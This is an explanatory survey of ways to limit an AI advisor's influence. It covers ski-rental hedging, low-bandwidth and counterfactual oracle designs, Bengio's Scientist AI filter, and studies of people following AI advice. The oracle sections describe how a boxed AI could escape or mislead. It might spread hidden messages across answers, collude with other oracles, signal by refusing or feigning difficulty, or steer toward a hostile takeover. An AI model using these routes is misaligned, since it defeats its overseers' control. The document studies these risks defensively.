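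Some people objected that the lock example hides most of the knowledge involved. The user must know that the machine exists, what the password opens and how to write a message the machine understands. The total might exceed the control she gains, although people can store much of this knowledge compactly because the laws of nature are regular. The objection has some force for agents in general, but it offers little reassurance about an advisor. A government or a large company already has the machine and knows how to work it, so the oracle only has to supply the last digit.

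### Limiting the damage by hedging

A user can also limit an advisor's influence by following advice only partway. Computer scientists have worked out what she gives up by doing so in problems where she must act before knowing the future. In the ski rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and she doesn't know how many days she will ski. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of b and the number of days.

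Without advice, she can rent for b − 1 days and then buy. She always pays less than twice the lowest possible cost, and no fixed plan has a better guarantee. With a forecast of the season's length, she could buy on the first day if the forecast is at least b days and otherwise rent forever. She then pays the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, but if it wrongly predicts a short season, she may go on renting for years, and there is no limit to her loss.

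In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024, first presented at a conference in 2018), Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina use a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to set how much she trusts the forecast. If the forecast is at least b, she buys at the start of day λb, rounded up. If it is lower, she waits until day b/λ to buy. They prove that she pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost if it is wrong, however wrong it is.

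| λ | Most she pays if the forecast is right | Most she pays if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow blindly | 1 × the best cost | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × | 11 × |
| 0.25 | 1.25 × | 5 × |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × | 3 × |
| 1 (ignores the forecast) | 2 × | 2 × |

Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and λ is 0.5. After a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, for a total of 149. If she skis for 100 days or more, the lowest possible cost is 100, so she pays 1.49 times as much as necessary. If the season ends on day 50, the lowest possible cost is 50, so she pays 2.98 times as much. After a forecast of a short season, she buys on day 200, and if the season lasts that long she pays 299 instead of 100.

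The skier can end up worse off by following the advice than by ignoring it, since she might pay three times the lowest possible cost instead of twice. The judge who knows the answering rule doesn't face this risk, but the skier doesn't need to know anything about the advisor's rule, aims or record.

She can do better by choosing at random which day to buy. With λ at 0.5 and expensive skis, Kumar and colleagues reduce the average cost to about 1.27 times the lowest possible if the forecast is right and 2.54 times if it is wrong. This assumes that whoever supplies the forecast cannot foresee her random choice. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that the trade-offs for both the fixed and the random plans are optimal.

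### When more advice doesn't help

The skier uses the forecast only to check whether it is at least b, so a yes-or-no answer would serve her as well as a number. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) proves that longer advice could not improve her guarantees under any fixed plan. In the paper's version, she buys on day 50 if the advisor says "long" and on day 100 if it says "short". She pays at most 1.49 times the best cost if the answer is right and at most 2.98 times if it is wrong.

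The proof compares two seasons. Suppose some other plan, with advice of any length, also guarantees a cost of at most 1.49 times the best when the advice is right. In a season of 150 days the best cost is 100, so correct advice must lead her to buy by day 50. If a malicious advisor gives the same advice in a season that ends on the day she buys, she pays for the skis and up to 49 days of rental, while the best cost is at most 50. Her cost is therefore at least 2.98 times the best.

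Longer advice helps with other problems. In online bidding, a player makes rising bids until one reaches a hidden number, and pays the sum of all the bids. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no limited number of bits gives the best trade-off for this problem. They also study bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the user wants to fill as few bins as possible. One of their methods uses at most 1.5 times the minimum number of bins if the advice is right and 6 times if it is wrong. Trusting the advice slightly less raises the first figure to 1.55 but lowers the second to 5.1.

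They also compare an advice bit with a random bit. When advice is always correct, an advice bit is at least as useful, because the advisor can state the best result of the coin toss. An advice bit can be less useful when the advice may be malicious, because nobody can corrupt the skier's own coin. Her best random plan then beats every fixed plan, even one with unlimited advice.

Hedging limits the user's loss much more than it limits the advisor's influence over her. Suppose the advisor is a ski shop that wants a sale, and every season length from 1 to 200 days is equally likely. If the skier hedges by buying on day 50 after "long" and on day 100 after "short", she buys in 75.5% of seasons when the shop always says "long" and in 50.5% when it always says "short". The shop can still shift her chance of buying by 25 percentage points, compared with 100 if she followed its answer blindly.

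The skier can hedge because she learns every morning whether the season has continued, and because renting is a tolerable fallback. An investor whose banker recommends putting everything into one company, an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, has neither advantage when she decides, but she can divide her money. If she never puts more than a tenth of it on one tip, a bad tip loses her at most that tenth. A company that asks an oracle whether to take over a supplier can limit its loss this way only if it can buy a small stake first. If the purchase is all or nothing and can't be reversed, the company has to rely on some other limit.

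## Proposed designs for AI oracles with restricted answers

A company that cannot hedge its decision depends on the design of its oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) analyzes and criticizes various ways of controlling an oracle. Much of the later work is about how to stop an oracle from persuading people to release it. But a company weighing a takeover also needs to know whether the oracle could give it bad advice, which a guarantee against release may not rule out.

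Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their two oracles for the worst case, in which some answer would get the oracle released and earn it the highest possible reward. They mention informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle often persuaded a person playing the supervisor to let it out.

### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list that excludes any answer likely to get it released. The designers can write the list by hand, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

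The list defines part of the question and the reward defines the rest. Suppose the list L contains companies on a stock exchange, and the user wants to know which share will do best over the next week. She can wait a week and then pay the oracle

$$R(o)=\frac{|L|-r(o)}{|L|-1},$$

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the one it named. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. A capable oracle might work out what the user wants without a formula, so Armstrong and O'Rourke think she could even ask for things that she can recognize but not define.

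The user reads every answer from this oracle, so an answer can make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". If ∅ is a blank answer, the condition is

$$\arg\max_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}\bigl(R(o')\mid o=\varnothing\bigr)=\arg\max_{o'\in L}\mathbb{E}\bigl(R(o')\bigr).$$

The condition is that the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best after it speaks. Suppose shares in companies A, B and C will rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle stays silent, and naming a company adds one percentage point to its rise. A then comes first whatever the oracle says, so the question meets the condition. If naming a company adds three points, B rises by 6% when named, which puts it ahead of A. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming either A or B. If naming a company adds five points, the oracle can make any of the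 three come first. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it.

The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many individually safe answers, much as the firm in an earlier section spread its information over many projects. A thousand yes-or-no answers can encode up to 125 characters of text.

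Several oracles could do the same thing together. Suppose the designers are confident that all 32 possible 5-bit messages are safe, but the user's question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. She could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is one of the 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Each oracle might supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

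The user can avoid this if she can check the first half before she asks for the second. Suppose a machine has 32 panels with 32 parts behind each. One oracle names a panel, and a technician opens it and confirms that the fault is there. The user rewards that oracle and shuts it down, and only then asks a second oracle to name the part. She can't do this with a ten-digit binary code that she can only test as a whole.

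The list of allowed answers keeps the oracle from escaping, but for the takeover question it has to include both "yes" and "no", and one of them is bad advice. The company's only protection against bad advice is the reward, which works if the oracle acts to maximize it and if it measures what the company wants. If managers set the reward by how well the takeover seems to be going after a year, the oracle gets the most reward by recommending takeovers that will look good at that point, whether or not they turn out well later.

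### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give any answer but has no motive to manipulate its readers. After it answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

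Let F be the quantity the user asks about, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule. Let I_E be 1 if an erasure E happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is $R=I_E\,S(F,o)$. With a squared penalty, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=-\Pr(E)\,\Bigl\{\operatorname{Var}(F\mid E)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\bigr)^2\Bigr\}.$$

Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the answer cannot affect F in those cases. The oracle controls only the last term, and its best answer is E[F | E], the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing from an answer that would get it released, because such an answer works only if somebody reads it, and the reward is then zero.

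In the charity example, the appeal's chance of success was 30% plus half the announced probability, and an advisor rewarded according to the Brier score announced 100%. Suppose the chance is 45% if donors see no forecast. A counterfactual oracle would announce 45%. Once donors read that forecast, the chance rises to 52.5%, so the forecast is slightly too low, though it would have been accurate if nobody had read it.

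Sometimes the user wants to know what would happen if no one saw the prediction. In the outbreak example, where every published forecast proved wrong, a counterfactual oracle can still give a definite answer. It predicts the outbreak that would happen without a warning, and the government then prevents it. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want such self-defeating predictions.

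Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were erased, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 made 7.8 if the forecast was 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its average squared error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. Even if the network predicts the original profits perfectly, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the original profit, which makes the average squared error about 19.

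Repeatedly training the network on published results instead would have raised its forecast from 6 towards 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit. Training it on erasures avoided this self-fulfilling forecast, although publishing a forecast of 6 still raised the profit by 30%. The network could not escape or plan, so the experiment confirms what a simple forecaster learns from the reward, but it doesn't show whether a capable system trained this way would refrain from manipulating its readers.

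Since this design doesn't rely on short answers, the user can ask for long ones, or ask many questions at once and add up the scores. She can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability, but the ordinary Brier penalty would then encourage the oracle to name an outcome that it considers very unlikely. The average penalty for an honest forecast is 0.25 when the probability is 50%, but only about 0.05 when it is 5%. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead use scores whose average rises with the probability of the named outcome. In one of them, the average is the probability squared, which gives 0.25 for the 50% outcome and 0.0025 for the 5% one.

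The automated system must be able to score the answer to every question. An oracle has no incentive to predict correctly whether a medical treatment works unless somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The user must also do without the erased answers. If she replaced them by asking a second oracle, the first would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. A reply in *Oracle paper*, an online discussion of the design, suggests making erasures rarer instead. But the oracle learns only from erasures, so if they happen once in 1,000 questions, it needs about a million questions to get 1,000 training examples.

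Holtman describes a variant that needs no real erasures. The oracle chooses its answer using an internal model in which people always see a blank screen, and then displays that answer in the real world. But people in the real world never see a blank screen, so the oracle has no direct record of what happens after one. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, because they learned no more from it about the current question than they would from a blank screen.

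The counterfactual design's guarantee covers more than release. If its assumptions hold, the oracle gains nothing by slanting any answer, so it has no reason to push the company towards the takeover. But an honest answer can still mislead the company. Suppose the company asks how profitable the supplier will be, and would leave the supplier alone if it got no answer. The oracle would forecast the supplier's profits without a takeover. To learn what a takeover would do, the company would have to commit to buying the supplier after some of the erasures.

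### When each protection fails

Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers works even if it has hidden aims, because ordinary software can reject any answer not on the list. The counterfactual oracle is safe only if its only goal is its reward for the current question.

| Problem | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle has aims besides its reward | It can still give only listed answers | It can write anything that serves those aims |
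| Some answer would get it released | The designers must keep that answer off the list | It gains nothing by giving that answer |
| An answer changes the outcome | It may choose an answer that makes itself true | It predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer |

A commenter in the *Oracle paper* discussion argues that one counterfactual oracle might help others. Suppose some answers would get one oracle released, and it would then free the rest. An oracle might give such an answer, even though doing so cannot directly earn it a reward, because it expects similar oracles to reason the same way.

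A designer could combine the two protections by giving a counterfactual oracle a short list of allowed answers. The list would stop an oracle with hidden aims from writing a message that helps it escape, and the counterfactual design would remove the incentive to choose any dangerous answer on the list. The combination adds less protection against bad advice, because an oracle with hidden aims could still choose the wrong answer from a list that contains no dangerous ones.

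### Questions people proposed

In the 2019 *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to ask either kind of oracle. His example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. A donor could ask a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, fund that team and a random one for a year, and reward the oracle if its team did better. However, naming one team out of a million conveys about 20 bits. By the counting bound, an oracle with a million possible answers might be able to make a one-in-a-million accident certain.

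According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle with ideas for getting the results of difficult human work early. One was to ask the oracle for the best posts that an AI safety forum would publish in some future period. After an erasure, an automated system would compare the oracle's text with the posts that readers ranked highest. An honest oracle would produce roughly what people would have written anyway. Wei Dai warned that the oracle might instead write text that attacked the program measuring the similarity.

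Wei Dai and a participant called William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S suggested using it to criticize a plan for building a safe AI system. People would list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle would pick one. They would then spend equal time on that line and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. A hostile oracle could waste only half of their time, but it might also choose a line that led them to a wrong conclusion.

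In Wei Dai's winning entry, the oracle would name a place where investigators would find evidence of a serious crime, such as a particular basement. They would search it and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of any crime they found. The list of possible answers would be long, because picking out one ten-meter square on the Earth's surface takes about 42 bits. Another entry used the same approach for software. The oracle would name a type of bug and a location in the code, and experts would look for the bug there.

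In these search tasks, people check the answer before they rely on it, so a false answer mostly wastes their time, though in the crime example it also invades innocent people's privacy. They can't check what the oracle leaves out, so it could keep them from finding a particular bug by repeatedly pointing to others.

Wei Dai also proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to choose the best of several courses of action. People would follow its advice, and judges would later reward it according to the results. Another participant found a case in which this fails. Suppose a hostile AI system is about to take over, and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile system would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle, though still confined to its box, would have an incentive to recommend a different action and allow the takeover.

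Armstrong gave $150 to a participant called cousin_it for finding a flaw that can affect even an honest counterfactual oracle. Suppose people ask the oracle to predict the message they would send back to themselves after a week without its answer. If a hostile system seizes control during that week, it can write the message, and the oracle will reproduce it. If people use several oracles whose forecasts overlap in time, the oracles could relay such a message back from years ahead, one week at a time.

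The discussion produced a partial remedy in which people stop using oracles for N days whenever an erasure hides a forecast about the next N days. A hostile message can then travel back one step but not along a chain. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers would also help, because it leaves little room for a message.

### Allowing a random subset of answers

Designers can also let chance decide which answers to allow. This approach, proposed in 2024, is meant for problems with a huge number of satisfactory answers, such as designing a machine or a computer program. The user has a program that checks whether an answer is satisfactory but can't detect whether the oracle has hidden something dangerous in it.

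Suppose S answers are satisfactory and D of them are dangerous. The designer picks a random function that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers whose number is 0. Each answer has a 1/m chance of being acceptable, so

$$\Pr(\text{some dangerous answer is allowed})\le\frac{D}{m},\qquad \Pr(\text{no satisfactory answer is allowed})<\frac{m}{S}.$$

The first bound is the sum of the chances for the D dangerous answers. The second follows from the variance of the number of satisfactory answers that remain, and requires only that the function treat the two answers in any pair independently.

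If there are a trillion satisfactory answers and a thousand dangerous ones, and m is ten million, the chance that any dangerous answer remains is at most 1 in 10,000. The chance that no satisfactory answer remains is below 1 in 100,000. Usually, about 100,000 satisfactory answers will remain, and the oracle can choose any of them.

The argument holds only if dangerous answers are rare. That is plausible if an answer is dangerous only when someone has carefully optimized it for a hostile purpose, but many dangers come from omissions. If half of all satisfactory plans for a laboratory's computers leave the network open to intruders, about half of the randomly allowed plans will too, and the oracle can pick one of them.

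The oracle can also convey one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, so a thousand questions can give it a thousand bits however strictly the designer restricts the answers. It could also weaken the restriction by refusing to answer and pretending that the problem is too hard, since the designer may then lower m to make the problem easier. In the example, lowering m to 1,000 would leave one dangerous answer on average. Comparing several oracles could expose a false refusal, unless they all refuse in the same cases.

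For suitable problems, the guarantee covers any rare kind of bad answer, including one that serves the user badly without releasing the oracle. It doesn't help with the takeover question, because when there are only two possible answers, the bad one isn't rare. A company with a program to check whether "yes" was right also wouldn't need the oracle.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All these designs try to control a system that may have aims of its own, whereas Bengio and colleagues try to train one that never acquires any. Under their design, developers may not train or select the predictor, Scientist AI (described earlier), based on the effects of its answers.

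The developers also separate facts from what people have said. Most text enters the dataset as a record such as "author A wrote that compound C is safe". "Compound C is safe" is a separate claim, and the predictor must estimate its probability. The aim is to predict what is true without imitating the text's writers or adopting their goals.

Separate software then releases either a single probability, with a fixed number of binary digits, or no prediction. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the predictor to estimate the chance p of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 0.1% if the software withholds the answer. If releasing the answer would raise that chance to 0.15%, the log-odds would rise by 0.41, so the software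 would release it. If releasing the answer would raise the chance to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by 0.69, so the software would withhold it.

This filter relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimates harm could get dangerous answers through. Theorem 5.26 bounds the chance that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the filter would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, over the whole deployment, by more than a limit set by the designers. They group predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

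$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

If in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, then the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across the bands is too.

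The difficult part is showing that the two numbers are small, because nobody can calculate them directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the filter misjudged 100 important messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw, such as a general tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm, might cause all 10,000 errors, and the share could then be close to 1%.

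They expect C_bad to be small because training gives no direct signal that favors dangerous predictors, so only an accidental correlation could make them more common. Testers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training errors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

Bengio and colleagues assume that both numbers are small, that training contains no signal about the consequences of answers, and that nobody has slanted the initial assumptions or the data towards harm. They also assume that an ideal predictor behind the filter would keep the total risk within the designers' limit. The filter alone doesn't ensure this, because it checks answers one at a time and many small risks can add up. Withholding an answer must also be the cautious choice, which it might not be in an emergency.

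The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, or interactions between several predictors. The design is also still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what separating facts from reported claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method for doing it.

The theorem can cover harms other than release, since the designers can specify any event as the harm, such as one company gaining too much power. But it gives little protection for a single decision. If the specified harm is a bad takeover, one wrong probability may be enough to cause it. If 1% of the predictors in some band make that error, R_shell is at least 1%, and if training could multiply that share by 100, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

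For advice on the takeover, the company would have to rely on Bengio and colleagues' separate argument that, with enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the best probabilities its data and initial assumptions support. Those probabilities could still be wrong about this supplier if the data contain too little about it.

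## Studies of people who receive short answers from AI

The effect of an oracle's answer on a decision depends partly on the reader. The theory covers users who know the answering rule and update by Bayes's rule, and users who respond by a fixed rule. Experiments and field studies have measured how real people respond to a label, a percentage or a risk score.

Most of these studies used honest systems that were sometimes wrong, so they measure how far people follow an answer, even when it is wrong. An advisor trying to steer a decision would choose its answers, and when to mislead, based on their effect on that decision. A few researchers came closer to testing this by planting wrong answers.

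### One bit about a stranger's age

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran the closest test of a one-bit answer in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the answering rule. Each of 377 participants in the United States saw 160 photographs of faces and, for each one, stated the probability that the person was over 21 when the picture was taken. An "AI Assistant" then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the probability. The payment rewarded accurate probabilities both before and after the answer.

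The answers came from a real age-recognition model, which classified 76.3% of the faces correctly. Its output was "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were under. Half of the people were over 21, so each answer provided about 0.21 bits of information about whether a person was over 21, slightly less than the prosecutor's best rule provides about the truth in that example.

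Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, participants moved their stated probability towards the answer by an average of 7.0 percentage points. They left their number unchanged 78.6% of the time, so when they revised it, they moved it by about 33 points on average. About one participant in twelve never changed a number.

The shift depended heavily on the participant's prior belief. When the answer agreed with a confident belief, the belief moved by less than one point. The table shows the shifts when the answer disagreed. Its last column gives the approximate shift for a Bayesian who knew the model's error rates and assumed that, within an age group, the model's errors were unrelated to her own.

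| Belief that the person is over 21 | Answer | Average shift towards the answer | Bayesian shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | 29 points | 4 points |
| Just below 50% | Over 21 | 8 points | 24 points |
| Just above 50% | Under 21 | 8 points | 32 points |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | 20 points | 7 points |

Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before. The factor after "Over 21" is 2.75, which is 82.5% divided by 30%. This changes a belief a lot if it is near 50% and very little if it is near 0% or 100%. The participants instead changed their beliefs more when they started near 0% or 100% than when they started near 50%.

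Kovach and colleagues fitted a flexible version of Bayes's rule, in which people can give too little weight to the answer or to their earlier belief. This version predicted the revised beliefs less well than a rule with only one adjustable number. Under that rule, a person whose belief already agrees with the answer keeps it. Anyone else moves part of the way to 50%, the nearest belief that the answer permits. The rule fits best when people move 56% of the way, which would raise a belief of 2.5% to 29%. Kovach and colleagues observed a rise to 32%.

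A large move away from near-certainty can be sensible. The participants' first judgments were on the right side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so many participants were overconfident. The answers raised this figure to 66.2%, still ten points below the model's accuracy.

But this way of responding does not satisfy Bayes plausibility, so an advisor could exploit it. Someone whose estimate starts at 2.5% raises it by 29 points on average if she hears "Over 21", and can lower it by at most 2.5 points if she hears "Under 21". Her average estimate could stay at 2.5% only if she heard "Over 21" in no more than about 8% of such cases. An advisor that wanted to raise her estimate could say "Over 21" every time. Kovach and colleagues did not test such an advisor, and people might eventually stop believing it.

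Telling people how accurate the model was made little difference. About half of the participants learned that it was right about 76% of the time and saw its accuracy for each age group next to every answer. The rest received no information about its accuracy. Both groups revised their beliefs in nearly the same way and ended up about equally accurate. When Kovach and colleagues asked afterwards how often the model had been right, the informed group said 68.2% on average and the other group said 67.0%.

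The informed participants knew the error rates for each age group but not how the errors varied from face to face, so they did not know the whole answering rule and could not calculate an exact Bayesian answer. Even so, in the theory, knowing the rule protects a user only if she uses that knowledge, and these participants mostly did not use what they knew.

### Labels and percentages in medicine

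Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. The studies described here use five of its categories, from 1 (normal) to 5 (probable cancer), so a suggested category carries at most 2.3 bits of information.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammogram categories supposedly suggested by an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

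A smaller experiment from October 2026 found a similar weakness in beginners but not in more advanced trainees. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases as written reports. Each report included a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away, and each resident saw only one of them.

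| Correct choice of next step | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage residents, cancers | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Advanced residents, cancers | 88% | 96% |

The advanced residents, who had all completed training in breast imaging, noticed when the AI estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, while the early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. However, each percentage for the cancers is based on about 25 judgments by ten people, and the residents read descriptions of images rather than the images.

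Both experiments compare right answers with wrong ones. The difference therefore includes both the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one, so it overstates the harm compared with no advice. It is still the relevant measure for steering, because an advisor that chooses which answer to give controls the whole difference.

Genuine advice changes fewer decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with their own first ratings and the output of a commercial AI system. The system gave one of four labels, from "no findings" to "high suspicion", and marked suspicious areas on the image.

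The residents changed their category in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their stated confidence in 19.2%. They changed the category in 5.4% of readings when the system found nothing and in 20% when it reported high suspicion. After a high-suspicion label, 63 of the 66 changes were to a higher category. Of all the category changes, 131 moved the rating closer to that of two experts and 80 moved it further away. Of the breasts that the experts put in category 4 or 5, the share that the residents also put in those categories rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

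The 9.7% may include changes that the residents would have made anyway, because no group looked at the images a second time without AI. The figure is also low because an honest system often agrees with the reader, which leaves nothing to change, however much the reader trusts AI. Studies by Dratsch et al. and Dusunceli Atman et al. measured what happens when a wrong answer from the AI gives readers a reason to depart from the right one.

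Both 2026 studies found that a short answer can change a trainee's decision, but they measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable. The evidence on experience is less consistent. The advanced residents in the October experiment resisted wrong estimates, but Cîrlig and colleagues point out that Dratsch and colleagues found an effect at every level of experience.

Initial confidence also mattered. The residents in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues changed 27% of the ratings to which they had given a confidence of 2 out of 5, and only 3.6% of those to which they had given 5. This does not necessarily contradict the experiment with faces, where the most confident beliefs moved furthest in cases where the answer contradicted the belief. Cîrlig and colleagues did not separate those cases, and a probability can fall from 98% to 78% without changing the decision based on it.

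Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the wider evidence on doctors who use AI and describes a trial in which incorrect advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Short signals can also help patients. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors used software that flags possible growths during the procedure. The share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors can check a flagged spot immediately, so they don't have to rely on the software's judgment alone. However, relying on AI may make doctors worse at finding growths without it. In another study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using it routinely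 to 22.4% afterwards, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

### Adding reasons to the answer

If free text is dangerous because of its arguments, a bare answer should persuade less than the same answer with an explanation. Two experiments support this prediction, but an explanation could also reduce an advisor's influence by helping people recognize a wrong answer.

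Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict from university records whether students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI system's prediction and then made a final choice. The system was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text.

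When the system disagreed with their first choice, participants switched 42.9% of the time (48% when the system was right and 34% when it was wrong). When it agreed, they switched less than 1% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%.

Text explanations and bar charts made people more likely to switch to the system's answer than a prediction alone did, while highlighting had no clear effect. Text was especially persuasive for participants with no experience of AI. They switched in 76.7% of cases where the system was right and they were wrong, but also in 73.3% of cases where the system was wrong and they were right, so the text made them follow the system without helping them judge when to do so. Among participants with AI experience who saw the text, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%, respectively.

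This analysis was exploratory, and its estimates are imprecise. Text multiplied the odds of switching by an estimated factor of about 6.5, with a plausible range of about 2 to 22. The explanations may not account for the whole difference, because the bare predictions and the texts came from different rounds of the study, which used different AI systems.

Many participants barely read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. The system's prediction in that case matched everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read further.

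In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model had assessed each car from its photographs and technical details. Some participants saw only its verdict, "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". Others also saw a written explanation, two extra verdicts, or both. The model based one extra verdict on the photographs alone and the other on the technical details alone. Its main verdict was right for 75% of the cars.

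Participants followed 74.6% of the system's correct verdicts when they saw explanations, compared with 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations led to more correct decisions because participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped participants detect the system's errors.

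The two extra verdicts had a similar effect on correct advice but made participants less likely to reject wrong advice. When the two agreed, showing them raised the share of correct main verdicts that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong ones that they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the main verdict was right equally often whether or not the other two agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right.

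After giving one yes-or-no answer, an advisor could gain influence by giving two more, even if those provided no evidence about whether the first was correct. Replacing a paragraph of explanation with several short verdicts from the same system may not make the system less persuasive.

When participants saw only the main verdict, they followed it 67.8% of the time when it was right and 56.2% when it was wrong. When they also saw the extra verdicts and explanations, they followed it 77.4% of the time when it was right and 64.6% when it was wrong. The gap between following right and wrong advice rose only slightly, from 11.6 to 12.8 percentage points. Participants did not record their own judgment first, so these figures include people who would have reached the same verdict without advice.

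Conversation allows an advisor to add facts and respond to objections. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models about political issues. Conversation persuaded people significantly more than a fixed message. The most persuasive models filled their replies with claims that people could check, which accounted for about half of the explainable differences in persuasion between models. More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But free text doesn't always change what people do. In a trial that Sánchez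 reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

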